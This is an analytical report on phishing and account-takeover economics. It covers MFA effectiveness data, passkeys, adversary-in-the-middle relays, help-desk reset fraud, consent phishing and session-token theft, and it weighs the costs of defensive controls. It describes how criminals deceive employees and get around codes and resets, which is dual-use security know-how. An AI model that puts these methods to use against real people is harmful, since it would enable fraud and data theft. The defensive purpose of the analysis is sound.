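On 1 June 2026 an attacker used automation to send fraudulent emails to more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours. The attacker asked some recipients for lists of unpaid customer invoices and asked payroll departments to redirect a salary. The software filled in different executives' names. The messages contained no malicious link or attachment and passed the standard checks on the sender's domain. Microsoft could still connect them, because they came from one domain through one bulk-mail service and had formatting typical of a particular programming tool. Two weeks later, in a campaign aimed at 107,000 people, an attachment's name contained a placeholder that the attacker's software had failed to fill in.

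Organizations targeted in the June 1 campaign received an average of only 1.6 messages each. If 3% of recipients report a suspicious message, as in the earlier example, there is about a 5% chance that anyone at such an organization will report one. Across all 67,000 recipients, the same rate would produce about 2,000 reports. A mail provider that serves thousands of organizations could therefore spot a campaign that hardly any of the targeted organizations would notice on their own. It would have to act quickly, because this attacker finished sending in less than a third of the time before the first victim's report in Oest's data.

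If defenders could block a sender as soon as the first report arrived, and 3% of messages were reported, an attacker would get about 33 messages through (1/0.03) before losing the domain or mail account used to send them. Writing a million individual messages would not help much unless the attacker also had about 30,000 separate senders. If each sender cost $10, an invented price, sending would cost about 30 cents a message, ten times what Czybik and colleagues estimate for searching and writing.

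An attacker might still accept that price. If 10% of recipients click and 7.42% of visitors become victims, 33 messages produce about 0.24 compromised accounts, so each account costs about $41 in senders. Using Verizon's figure of about $700 for the asking price of an ordinary account, the campaign would stay profitable until a sender cost around $170. The rates come from different groups of people, so this estimate is rough, but the margin is wide enough that quick blocking alone probably wouldn't make phishing unprofitable.

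### Passwords that attackers already hold

Attackers can get passwords without sending any messages. Some passwords come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and other login data from an infected computer. Others come from break-ins at online services, and criminals try these elsewhere because people reuse passwords. Attackers can also guess, for example by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Guessing of one kind or another makes up more than 97% of attacks on logins, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Software can make such guesses almost for free, so guessing's share of attempts is a poor guide to its share of successful break-ins.

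Adding up leaked records greatly overstates the number of usable logins. SOCRadar, a security company summarizing Microsoft's 2025 data, reports that 85% of the usernames targeted in spraying attacks had appeared in leaks, in three separate collections on average. If that were typical, a billion leaked records would contain only about 330 million different usernames, and many of their owners would have changed the password since. The targeted usernames may not be typical, because attackers probably took many of them from leaks.

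How well a stolen password works also depends on where it came from. *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), by Thomas and others at Google, compared a year of data on passwords from breaches, phishing and keyloggers, which are programs that record what people type. Oest and colleagues cite it and a later study for the finding that phished credentials work most reliably for criminals, because phishing also yields other personal information about the victim.

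The same fraud data suggest how fast a phished password loses value. The first fraudulent transaction could come less than an hour after the victim's visit. The average delay was 5.2 days, and about 96% of the fraud took place within two weeks. The credentials of 64% of the victims who suffered fraud also appeared in a public collection, after an average of 6.9 days. Criminals seem to have used the accounts before passing the passwords on, so public collections may consist largely of passwords already used for fraud. The figures don't show how long an unused password would have kept working.

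If attackers obtain new working passwords at a steady rate, the number they hold at any time equals that rate multiplied by the average time a stolen password keeps working. At 100,000 new passwords a day, each lasting ten days, they would hold a million working passwords, however many billions of old records were in circulation. Halving the lifetime would halve that number, even if attackers could persuade every target. But if they used most passwords on the first day, it would not halve the number of accounts they entered.

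### What a patient attacker can get around

Filters, blocklists and takedowns mostly slow an attacker down. They act on a particular message, address or supplier, and the attacker can change all three. Chen and colleagues list several research systems that rewrite phishing emails to get past detectors. An attacker can also avoid email filters by calling people instead. Malicious calls through Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program, had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026, although they still numbered only about 10,000 a week in Microsoft's data. Sending emails in small batches from many domains also makes each batch harder to notice. This costs more per message and takes longer, but it sets no firm limit on how many logins an attacker can steal, as long as each is worth more than the extra expense.

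Once a company resets an account's password, the old one is useless however long the attacker waits, so resets limit what attackers can get from old leaks. With a freshly phished password, the reset has to come before the attacker's first login. The company in Oest's study managed this for some customers because it could tell from its logs who had just visited a phishing site, and it flagged or secured tens of thousands of accounts during the study. Fraud came after an average delay of 5.2 days, which left plenty of time for a reset, but an automated attacker could log in within seconds of the theft. An attacker could also avoid appearing in the logs by building phishing pages that load nothing from the real company. Against such attacks, a reset would usually come too late, and only the login system itself could keep the attacker out, for example by asking for a second proof of identity.

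## Multi-factor authentication: measured protection and actual coverage

A second proof of identity protects against deception only if the person logging in can't hand it over as easily as the password.

### What a deceived person can hand over

Suppose the payroll clerk from the first example again opens a link to an imitation of the company's login page and enters a password. If the company relies on passwords alone, the attacker can use that password on the real page, immediately or weeks later. The real site checks only that the password matches its records, then issues a session token to whoever typed it.

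When the clerk sets up an authenticator app, the app and the company's site store the same secret number. Both then combine it with the current time to calculate a six-digit code, which usually changes every 30 seconds. The clerk must enter this code as well as the password, so an attacker who has only guessed the password or bought it from a leak can't log in. But the code depends only on the secret and the time, so it is the same whichever page the clerk types it into. The imitation page asks for it after the password, and the attacker's software enters both at the real site within seconds. The same attack works on codes sent by text message.

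Approval through a phone prompt is no harder for an attacker to obtain. The attacker enters the clerk's password at the real site, the site sends a prompt to the clerk's phone, and the clerk, who is trying to log in, approves it. Some systems display a number at login that the user has to enter on the phone. This helps against prompts the user didn't trigger, but here the imitation page can show the clerk the right number. Security companies call this relay an adversary-in-the-middle attack.

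A passkey works differently. During setup, the clerk's device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for the company's web address. The private key stays with the clerk, on the device or in a password manager, and the site stores the public key. A login then takes four steps:

1. The site sends the browser a new random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the page the clerk is actually on, and the device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
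3. The clerk unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the random number and the address.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the number and address are the right ones.

An imitation page has the wrong address, even if only by one letter, so the device finds no passkey and the clerk has nothing to approve. The attacker could forward the real site's random number to the imitation page, but a signature made there would cover the imitation's address, and the real site would reject it. Even a cooperative clerk can't help the attacker here, because the clerk has never seen the private key and can't change the address that the browser supplies. A security key works the same way but keeps the private key in a small physical device.

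Perfect persuasion therefore raises *a*, the share of credentials that open an account in the yield formula, to nearly 1 for both passwords and relayed codes. If an account accepts only a passkey, *a* stays at zero for this kind of attack.

Attackers can get around a passkey without an imitation page. Microsoft (2025) describes consent phishing, in which people grant a malicious app permission to use their account. The victim logs in at the real site, with a passkey if necessary, and the app's access can outlast a later password change. Microsoft also describes attacks that misuse device codes, the short codes people enter on a phone or computer to log in on a television. If the attacker starts such a login and the victim enters the code at the real site, the site logs in the attacker's device. Employers can switch off device codes and stop staff from approving new apps, so these are gaps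 in how organizations set up their systems more than flaws in passkeys. Some password managers also let people share passkeys, which employers can prevent by requiring passkeys that cannot leave the device. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have also used passkeys as a lure.

### Microsoft's comparison of accounts with and without MFA

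Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated how much MFA protects work accounts. They studied users of Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organizations, from April to September 2022.

Microsoft can't count the compromised accounts directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody, and checking every suspicious account by hand would cost too much. Meyer and colleagues instead used the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many people have a condition that often goes unreported. If a clinic has treated 200 people for an addiction, and a survey suggests that one addicted person in ten has been to the clinic, the area has about 2,000 addicted people. In this study, specialists' reviews of suspicious accounts took the place of the clinic's records,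 and a random sample of all accounts took the place of the survey.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts that specialists found | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all compromised accounts | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Estimated number of compromised accounts | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated risk for an account | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%, calculated the same way as vaccine effectiveness. Meyer and colleagues also stress that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure during the five months. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 99% of accounts without MFA did too.

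Sampling error barely affects the result, since the reduction is still 98.9% at the least favorable ends of both confidence intervals. The multipliers matter more. Specialists found only ten times as many compromised accounts without MFA as with it, but the estimated totals differ by a factor of 119 because the specialists seem to have found one in 39 of the compromised accounts with MFA and only one in 466 of those without. Judging by the estimated rates, each group contained roughly 700 million accounts, so applying the same multiplier to both would give a reduction of about 91%. Meyer and colleagues do not explain why the multipliers differ so much. Organizations also chose whether to use MFA, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways.

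A separate test on leaked passwords avoids most of these problems, because every attacker in it had the right password. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and examined the 30 days before Microsoft discovered each leak. They found 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had demonstrably tried the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks and failed on about 113 accounts.

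The failure rate was 1.66% for codes sent by text message, 0.99% for codes from Microsoft's authenticator app and 0.97% for approvals in the app. The app failed about 41% less often than text messages, which is a clearer description than Meyer and colleagues' statement that text messages are 40.8% less effective. This is a difference of about seven accounts in a thousand. The comparison does not include passkeys or security keys, so the 98.56% figure applies to methods whose codes or approvals a deceived person can give to an attacker.

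### Why the result depends on the attackers

An attacker with a leaked password usually has to give up when the site asks for a code, because the account's owner isn't there to supply it. In a relay attack, the attacker gets the code from the owner, who is logging in at that moment. Codes can therefore appear extremely effective in a study because few of the attackers were using relays.

Microsoft's alerts from April to June 2025 suggest that relays were rare among attempts:

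| Type of attack on logins | Share |
|---|---|
| Password guessing | over 97% |
| Session tokens stolen by malicious software | 2.4% |
| Relays through an imitation page | 0.24% |
| Attacks on login infrastructure | 0.17% |
| Attacks on MFA itself | 0.0033% |
| Consent phishing | 0.0005% |

With this mix, a defense that stopped every guess and nothing else would block 97% of attacks. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) recommends phishing-resistant MFA and adds that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how MFA performs against deception. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* reports from Microsoft's 2024 report that password attacks made up over 99%, but that category included phishing, so the share of guessing can't be compared between the two years.

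Microsoft's figures are also shares of attempts, and most guesses fail, whereas a relay succeeds whenever the victim completes the login. Verizon's count of breaches doesn't separate out relays, but phishing and pretexting together started more breaches than stolen credentials did, so deception accounts for a far larger share of successful attacks than of the attempts in Microsoft's table.

The 99.22% would fall if relays became more common, even though the codes would work exactly as before. To estimate the drop, we assume that every attack that got past MFA in 2022 was of a kind that codes can't stop, and that such attacks hit accounts with and without MFA equally often. If these attacks became ten times as common while guessing stayed the same, attackers would compromise 0.079% of accounts with MFA and 1.078% of those without, and the effectiveness of MFA would drop to 93%. If they became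 a hundred times as common, it would drop to 56%.

A 2019 Google study by Doerfler and others, cited by Meyer and colleagues, shows the same dependence directly. MFA and extra checks on suspicious logins stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks on consumer accounts. Targeted attacks therefore got through at six times the rate of bulk phishing. Software that writes to each person individually could bring some of that targeting to mass campaigns, although a personalized message alone doesn't match what a patient human attacker can do. The Google percentages apply to accounts known to have come under attack, so they aren't comparable with the 99.22%, which covers all accounts.

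There is little sign so far that automation has transformed the attacks themselves. In a November summary of its annual report, Microsoft (2026) says that AI-orchestrated attacks were still few, and that the ones it had seen got in through known flaws in software exposed to the internet. MFA would not have stopped those. But relays don't require advanced AI. Criminals could already rent them from services such as Tycoon2FA, and language models mainly make it easier to lure victims to the phishing page.

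### Security keys at Google

Google is the best-known early example of a large company moving all its staff to phishing-resistant login. It began requiring security keys in early 2017, and in July 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had confirmed no work account takeovers among its more than 85,000 employees since then.

At the rate that Meyer and colleagues estimated for accounts with ordinary MFA, attackers would have compromised about 23 of 85,000 accounts in that time. Google is also a more attractive target than most organizations. However, the estimate of 23 includes compromises that nobody noticed, and Google could report only those it knew about. If Google had detected one in 39, as the specialists at Microsoft apparently did, it would have expected to confirm less than one compromise. Google presumably monitors its own staff much more closely, but the way the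 login works is still a stronger reason to trust security keys than Google's report.

### How many people use it

The most detailed adoption figures come from Okta, which runs employee logins for other organizations. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) found that 70% of Okta users logged in with MFA in January 2025. Only 14.0% used a phishing-resistant method, up from 8.6% a year earlier. About 93% still typed a password at least once that month, and 15.3% used codes sent by text message.

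Estimates of when phishing-resistant login will become normal depend on how one extends that trend. The share will reach 90% about 14 years after January 2025 if it keeps rising by 5.4 percentage points a year, or in just under four years if it keeps growing by 63% a year. New technologies often spread quickly at first and slow down once only reluctant users are left, so the actual time will probably be somewhere in between.

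MFA adoption ranged from 87% in technology to 42% in transportation and warehousing, with retail at 52%. Adoption was higher in small organizations than in large ones. In organizations with 1,250 to 3,999 employees, 77% of users had MFA, compared with 71% in those with 4,000 to 19,999.

These figures cover organizations that pay for a login service, which are probably more careful than average. A small firm that runs on a few shared email accounts isn't in the data, so Okta's results for small customers may not apply to small firms in general. The same problem affects comparisons between countries. CRN Asia's *India nears MFA saturation as enterprises shift focus to passwordless security* reports that MFA adoption among Okta's Indian customers reached 89.4%, far above the global average. This may reflect which Indian companies buy Okta's service more than how people in India usually log in.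 Liu gives no separate rate for Africa because Okta combines it with Europe and the Middle East.

ITPro reports that 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers used MFA in 2024, lower than Okta's figure of 70%. The gap may be partly because the Microsoft figure counts customers, while Okta's counts people.

Organizations are also slow to fix gaps in their MFA coverage. Verizon's 2026 report found that only 23% of third-party organizations, such as suppliers and contractors, had fully fixed missing or weak MFA on their cloud accounts. A company that secures its own logins well may have given several suppliers with these gaps access to its data.

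Consumer figures are newer but just as selective. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports data from the password manager Dashlane for the year to June 2026. Among its users, 57% had stored at least one passkey, up from 40% the year before, but passkeys accounted for only 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. Password manager users care more about security than most people, so the shares for the general public are probably lower.

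Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using passkeys. In a survey of security professionals by Okta and Yubico, a maker of security keys, 87% knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with a password (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). Many employees can't choose how they log in, because their employer decides which methods its systems accept.

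### The exposure that remains

Coverage and effectiveness combine in a simple formula. If C is the share of accounts that have a defense and E is the share of successful attacks that it prevents, the remaining exposure is

R = (1 − C) + C × (1 − E)

The first term covers accounts without the defense, and the second covers the defense's failures. R is the fraction of the original yield that attackers still get, provided they attack protected and unprotected accounts equally often. To recover the original yield, they would have to multiply their attempts by 1/R.

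| Case | C | E | R | Increase in attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any MFA, 2022 attackers | 70% | 99.22% | 31% | 3.3 times |
| Any MFA, with relays 100 times as common | 70% | 56% | 61% | 1.6 times |
| Any MFA, Microsoft's 2024 customers | 41% | 99.22% | 59% | 1.7 times |
| Phishing-resistant login only | 14% | 100% | 86% | 1.2 times |

Against the attackers of 2022, almost all the remaining exposure comes from users who don't have MFA. Making MFA perfect would lower R only from 30.5% to 30%, while extending it from 70% to 80% of users would lower R to about 21%.

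The last row of the table is the best estimate for an attacker who can relay codes at will. This attacker gets in wherever there is no phishing-resistant login, and loses only 14% of the original yield. Defenders can't count on facing the 2022 mix of methods, because attackers can choose which method to use. Making up the 14% loss takes 1.2 times as many messages, which costs almost nothing at three cents each, so current coverage does not meaningfully limit the number of logins stolen worldwide. At 99% coverage, an attacker would need 100 times as many messages and would begin to run out of new people to write to.

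The formula treats all accounts as equally valuable. If employers start with administrators and finance staff, 14% coverage could protect much more than 14% of what attackers want. If the covered accounts hold half of an organization's total value, for example, 50% of the value would remain exposed. Okta required MFA for administrators who log in to its control panel, and Liu reports that every customer's administrators had it by August 2025. The rule was for MFA in general, so some of those administrators may still be vulnerable to relays.

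An organization's exposure depends as much on how coverage is distributed as on the average, because an attacker needs only one unprotected account. Even a company where 99.6% of employees have phishing-resistant login, about the level Microsoft reports for its own employees and devices, has two exposed people in every 500. Okta's 14% average could mean that every organization protects 14% of its staff, which would leave nearly all of them open to a persistent attacker. It could also mean that 14% of organizations protect everyone and the rest protect no one, in which case those 14% would be closed to this kind of attack.

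### Weaker methods left switched on

All these calculations assume that someone with a passkey can log in only with the passkey. Many sites also accept a password and code, which an attacker can target instead. The imitation page leaves out the passkey option and shows only boxes for a password and a code. When a deceived person fills them in, the attacker enters both at the real site and logs in without having to defeat the passkey.

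An account is only as secure as the weakest method it accepts, including methods that its owner never uses. Its security can also depend on other accounts. Suppose a shop accepts either a passkey or a code sent by email, and the email account has only a password. Anyone who gets that password can enter both accounts. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) discusses account access graphs, which map each account's login and recovery methods and the dependencies between accounts. In such a graph, an attacker's easiest route to a target account may start several accounts away.

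In the exposure formula, C should count only accounts that refuse the weaker methods. If half of the 14% with phishing-resistant login could also get in with a password and code, effective coverage would be 7% and the remaining exposure 93%. Okta's data give some indication of how common such overlap might be. Only 7% of users went a month without typing a password, so at least half of those who used a phishing-resistant method also typed a password that month. Some may have needed the password and a security key together, which is safe from relays, and others may have typed it into an app that doesn't support passkeys. The figures don't separate these cases from accounts that accept a password and code as an alternative to the phishing-resistant method.

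Companies keep the weaker methods because people lose phones, change computers and use old software. Meyer and colleagues note that extra login steps can increase lockouts, and a consumer site that locks out its customers loses business. Dashlane recommends that services remove passwords and one-time codes and set a deadline for requiring passkeys, but Muncaster reports that few have done so. One exception is LY Corporation, which has announced a spring 2027 deadline for Yahoo Japan users.

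An employer can move faster because it controls both the login system and the devices. It can start by refusing passwords and codes for the accounts an attacker could use to do the most damage, while still accepting them for other accounts. An employee who then loses the only device with a passkey can't fall back on a code and has to go through account recovery, often by calling the help desk.

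## Account recovery, help desks and stolen sessions

An employee who has lost every passkey has no cryptographic way to prove who they are, so a person usually has to judge whether the caller is genuine. An impostor who passes that check gets a working login without defeating the passkey. Attackers can also turn a brief break-in into lasting access by registering their own device. Or they can bypass the login altogether by exploiting the permissions employees give to outside applications, or by stealing the session tokens stored in employees' browsers.

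### Resets by the help desk

To get a login reset through a help desk, an attacker needs an employee's name, enough personal details to answer the agent's questions, and an agent who can reset logins. The agent removes the employee's existing second authentication factor and issues a temporary password, which the attacker uses to log in at the real site. The company's records then show a support ticket, a reset and a login from an unfamiliar device, the same records that a real employee with a new phone would leave.

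Scattered Spider, a loose group of English-speaking criminals, made this method notorious. According to Mandiant (2025), the group first targeted telecommunications companies to move victims' phone numbers to SIM cards it controlled, then turned to ransomware and data theft in early 2023. It tends to attack one industry at a time. It targeted finance in late 2023, for example, and food services in May 2024.

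The best-known attacks attributed to the group hit two casino companies in September 2023. Caesars Entertainment told US regulators that attackers had deceived an outsourced IT support vendor. The attackers copied Caesars' loyalty program database, which held driver's license or Social Security numbers for many members. MGM Resorts estimated that an attack the same month cut its earnings by about $100 million. Neither company's filing gives the number of calls the attackers made or how many agents turned them down.

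IT Brief New Zealand reports that Scattered Spider attacked British retailers in April 2025 after a five-month pause. The chairman of Marks & Spencer later told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone and that a third party was involved. A company with strict reset rules is therefore still exposed if a contractor's agents can reset its logins without following them.

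Other criminals have since copied the method. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports data from Coveware, a firm that helps extortion victims respond. Scattered Spider carried out most of these help desk deceptions in 2023, but by the third quarter of 2025 several groups were calling support lines to get passwords reset or new devices approved.

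Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organizations share information about threats, recommends that help-desk agents confirm a caller's identity through a separate channel and never reset a login during the call requesting it. SC Media's *Health-ISAC warns of ShinyHunters’ increasing attacks on healthcare SSO accounts* (2026) adds that high-risk users should undergo additional checks.

If the help desk hangs up and calls the number on file, the real employee can say that they never asked for a reset. This check fails if the attacker has taken over the phone number, as Scattered Spider did in its early years. It also fails if the attacker has already phoned the employee and persuaded them to confirm the request, but attackers usually haven't contacted the employee.

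### Registering the attacker's own device

When an employee approves a prompt or types a code into a fake login page, the attacker gets a single session, which the company may end within the hour. An attacker who adds an authenticator app to the account before then can log in again later without the employee's help. In its description of the August phone attack on its own staff, ReliaQuest (2026) lists a quick attempt to add an authenticator among the usual steps of such attacks.

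The company can see a new authenticator appear minutes after a login from an unfamiliar device. Changing the password is not enough to remove an intruder, because an open session or an added authenticator could keep working. ReliaQuest ended the attacker's sessions, expired the password and reset every authentication method on the account.

Blocklists are too slow to help much against short-lived phishing sites. ReliaQuest says attackers now typically register an imitation domain and abandon it within the hour, but Oest and colleagues found that the first victim visited a phishing site almost nine hours before any blocklist included it.

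A stronger control is to accept a new authenticator only from someone who uses an existing passkey on a company-managed device. An attacker with a relayed session has neither. At Sophos, the compromised account did not have permission to enroll devices, which had the same effect. New employees have no existing passkey, so the employer has to deliver the first one in some other way, for example by handing them a security key on their first day.

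ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into ReliaQuest, but SOCRadar examined the group's posts and concluded that they did not demonstrate access to ReliaQuest's networks, according to Muncaster (2026), in *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims After ShinyHunters Incident*.

### Permission for an outside application

Many online services let employees connect other software to their accounts, such as a tool that copies customer records into a spreadsheet. Each approved tool gets its own token, which often stays valid until someone withdraws the permission. Consent phishing, which tricks an employee into approving an attacker's tool, works even against employees who log in with passkeys, because the attacker uses the token instead of logging in.

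Attackers used this feature against customers of Salesforce, which sells cloud databases for customer records. They phoned employees, often at English-speaking branches of multinational companies, and posed as IT support. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they led employees to Salesforce's real page for connecting applications and got them to connect a malicious version of Data Loader, a tool for moving records in bulk.

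Defenders can look for an unfamiliar application followed by large downloads. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks the callers as UNC6040, found that the callers automated the downloads and sent them through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They also switched from trial accounts to compromised accounts at unrelated organizations when registering their applications, which made the campaign harder to trace.

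The FBI dates the calls from October 2024, while Krebs on Security (2025) dates the campaign from May 2025. By October 2025 a website tied to ShinyHunters was threatening to publish the stolen data unless Salesforce or the individual companies paid. The callers may not have made these demands, which MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods, attributes to a separate group that called itself ShinyHunters.

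In June 2025 Google put the number of affected organizations at about 20. Nobody outside the groups knows how many companies they called, so we can't calculate a success rate. Google later found that it was also a victim. The attackers took contact details and notes about small and medium businesses, mostly public information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Among Victims in Ongoing Salesforce Data Theft Campaign*. Google's clean record with security keys up to 2018 isn't evidence about this route.

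CRN's *5 Things To Know On Salesforce Data Theft Attacks* reports that Salesforce advised customers to use MFA, limit each user's access and manage connected applications carefully. Only the last of these would have stopped a logged-in employee from connecting the attackers' tool. A company can require an administrator to approve every new application, or allow only those on a fixed list.

Administrator approval doesn't help when attackers steal from the supplier of an application the company had good reason to approve. The FBI's notice also covers UNC6395, a group that reached Salesforce data in August 2025 with tokens stolen from Drift, a chat application that many companies had connected to Salesforce. Google estimated that this affected more than 700 organizations, about 35 times its June figure for the phone campaign. The attackers didn't have to deceive anyone at those organizations.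 A similar attack on the software supplier Klue in June 2026 exposed business contacts and pricing details from many of its customers.

### From customer databases to single sign-on

During 2026, the callers associated with ShinyHunters increasingly targeted single sign-on accounts. One such account can open Salesforce, Microsoft 365 and other services with a single login, so a successful call can yield more data than one aimed at a single database. SC Media names Medtronic, DentaQuest, iRhythm and OneMedical among the healthcare companies affected by recent attacks.

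The attack on ReliaQuest is one of the few publicly known to have failed. It failed because the company's applications opened only on devices it already trusted.

It is unclear who is behind the current calls. In November 2026 the login company Okta linked a group of callers previously associated with ShinyHunters to a new extortion site called INCEPTION, but nobody has confirmed who runs the site, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). ShinyHunters' claimed return is also unverified, according to Ofonagoro's *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (2026). Organizations gain little from following these names, because the calls and the controls against them stay much the same.

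### Copied session tokens

Malware on an employee's computer can copy a session token even after a passkey login. A relay can capture a token only if the account accepts a login method that the relay can pass on, such as a password and code.

Attackers often combine relays with telephone calls. The Hacker News' *Fake IT Calls Target Executives in Microsoft 365 Data Theft and Extortion* (2026) describes a group that poses as the help desk, captures executives' tokens and takes data from Microsoft 365 and other cloud services. Email lets attackers use relays on a much larger scale. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* describes a campaign that targeted tens of thousands of users with false notices about their employer's code of conduct.

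The main sign of a copied token is that a session suddenly appears on a different device or network. Companies can shorten sessions to limit how long a copy works, but users then have to log in more often. Shorter sessions won't protect much data if the attacker's software starts downloading immediately. In the attack on Sophos, the session lasted 54 minutes, which was long enough for an automated download if the company's access rules had allowed one.

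A more reliable control is to bind the token to the device. During login, the browser creates a pair of keys, and the computer's security chip holds the private key. The site regularly requires a new signature from that key to extend the session. An attacker who copies the token to another computer can't produce the signature, so the copy soon stops working. Both the browser and the site have to support the method, and older computers may lack a suitable chip.

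Device binding doesn't help if the attacker works through the employee's own computer, because every request then comes from the correct device, with a valid token and a trusted network address. Google describes callers who ask employees to share their screens through Zoom, Teams or Quick Assist, supposedly to fix a security problem or help move company data. In one case, a caller spoke to the same employee five times over three days.

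Employers can block remote-control programs they don't use and stop outsiders from taking control of employees' computers through meeting software. But an employee who does everything the caller asks could still open the files and send them. The only limits then are what the employee's account can reach and how much data it can send out.

The group behind these calls, known as Silent Ransom or Luna Moth, has also sent people to its targets' offices. Coveware's report on the second quarter of 2026, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, describes impostors who walked into law offices posing as IT staff and persuaded employees to let them use their computers. In its next quarterly report, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), Coveware predicts that such campaigns will have affected most of the 100 largest US law firms by the time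 they end. Coveware sells services to extortion victims, and it admits that it chose alarming language on purpose.

### How common these routes are

Phishing and other ways of deceiving people (social engineering) were again the most common way into the organizations that Coveware helped in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware saw attackers misuse password and MFA resets, help desks, account recovery and application permissions. Break-ins using stolen credentials also became more common, while those using software flaws or compromised remote access became less common. Remote access had accounted for more than half of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025.

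These rankings rest on few cases. Coveware's second-quarter shares for industries and company sizes, such as 17.2%, 14.1% and 35.4%, all fit a total of 99 cases. If the same total applies to the criminal groups, ShinyHunters' 12% was about a dozen cases. The group's share fell to 4% in the third quarter, but a difference of perhaps eight cases could be partly chance, and the mix of victims who hired Coveware may have changed.

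Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) also finds that attackers most often got in through deception. In its survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders at organizations hit by ransomware, 26% blamed malicious email, 24% phishing, 23% compromised credentials and 18% software flaws. The share blaming software flaws fell 14 percentage points in a year. Software flaws accounted for 31% of Verizon's broader set of breaches, most of them older, so deception may be the most common method in extortion cases but not among break-ins overall. The Sophos survey also relies on victims knowing how the attackers got in, which is hard when a reset or an approved application looks like ordinary work.

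None of these figures isolates help-desk resets, but Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reports on a slightly narrower category. Social engineering started 36% of the incidents it handled between May 2024 and May 2025, and more than a third of those, or at least 12% of all incidents, involved methods other than phishing. These methods include help-desk deception, but also false system messages and malicious sites placed high in search results, so help desks alone probably account for well below the combined share.

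In Microsoft's 2025 alerts, token theft by malicious software was ten times as common as relays, and consent phishing made up only one attempt in 200,000. Yet attackers got into Google and other large companies by phoning employees and persuading them to approve an application, so we can infer little about losses from the number of attempts. In early 2026 Microsoft saw signs of phishing with device codes, though not yet on the scale of other email attacks.

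Coveware believes large companies are more exposed to these methods than small ones, while small and medium companies are more often breached through unpatched flaws and compromised remote access. A large company has more help desk agents who can reset a login, and they are less likely to recognize a colleague's voice.

### The defenses when everyone complies

Under perfect persuasion, a control holds only if the people the attacker contacts lack the power to give way.

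| Control | Result if everyone complies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks personal questions | Attacker gets the reset | Minutes per call |
| Agent calls the number on file | Attacker must also persuade the employee | Short delay |
| Manager confirms the request | Attacker must also persuade the manager | Manager's time |
| Employee appears in person | Attacker must send someone | Travel and lost work |
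| Reset requires an existing key | Impostor can't get the reset | Spare keys |
| Administrator approves applications | Attacker must persuade an administrator | Slower access to new software |
| Token bound to device | Copied token soon stops working | Updated browsers, sites and devices |

Requiring a second person to approve each reset helps a great deal when persuasion works only some of the time, but gives no protection if everyone complies. In the earlier example, with 5% compliance and 50 calls, an attacker has a 92% chance of at least one reset. If a manager must also confirm each request, and managers independently give way 5% of the time, each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success and 50 attempts give a 12% chance of at least one reset. The attacker would need about 1,000 attempts to get back to 92%. One company would probably notice that many, but they would be much harder to spot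 if spread over hundreds of companies. It is also optimistic to treat the two approvals as independent, because a manager may assume that the help desk has already checked.

Requiring administrator approval helps mainly by reducing the number of people an attacker can usefully call. If each of five administrators gives way 5% of the time, an attacker who calls each one once has a 23% chance of success. If any of 50 employees could approve the application, the chance would again be 92%. A perfectly persuasive attacker would succeed in both cases, so a fixed list of applications that no single administrator can change is a stronger defense.

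In-person checks also help even when some staff are deceived, though they can be beaten. The impostors in the law offices passed as IT staff, and a forged identity card could fool a receptionist. But each attempt requires someone to travel and risk being filmed or arrested, so attackers can't scale up office visits the way they can use software to make thousands of calls at once.

Requiring an existing key for a reset is the strongest of these controls against an impostor on the phone, provided that the help desk agent cannot override it. An attacker could still call the real employee and ask them to approve a new device with their own key, but the company can block this by accepting only devices it manages. Employees who have lost every key are a harder problem, because an impostor could also use any exception made for them.

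The cost of refusing such exceptions depends on how often people lose their keys. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 employees with one key each, and 5% of them lose it each year. If each loss means half a day without access before an in-person check, the company loses 250 working days a year, or $100,000 at $400 a day. If each employee had a second key and only one in ten of those who lost a key lost both, the cost would fall to $10,000. Spare keys priced at $25 each and lasting five years would cost $50,000 a year, less than the $90,000 they save.

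Some lockouts are more disruptive than average, such as when a doctor can't open patient records during a shift or a remote worker is a day's travel from the nearest office. An employer could station a trusted person at more sites, or give temporary access to a few essential systems while the full account stays locked. If an impostor obtained that temporary access, the damage would depend on what those systems allow.

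## Employees who are bribed or threatened

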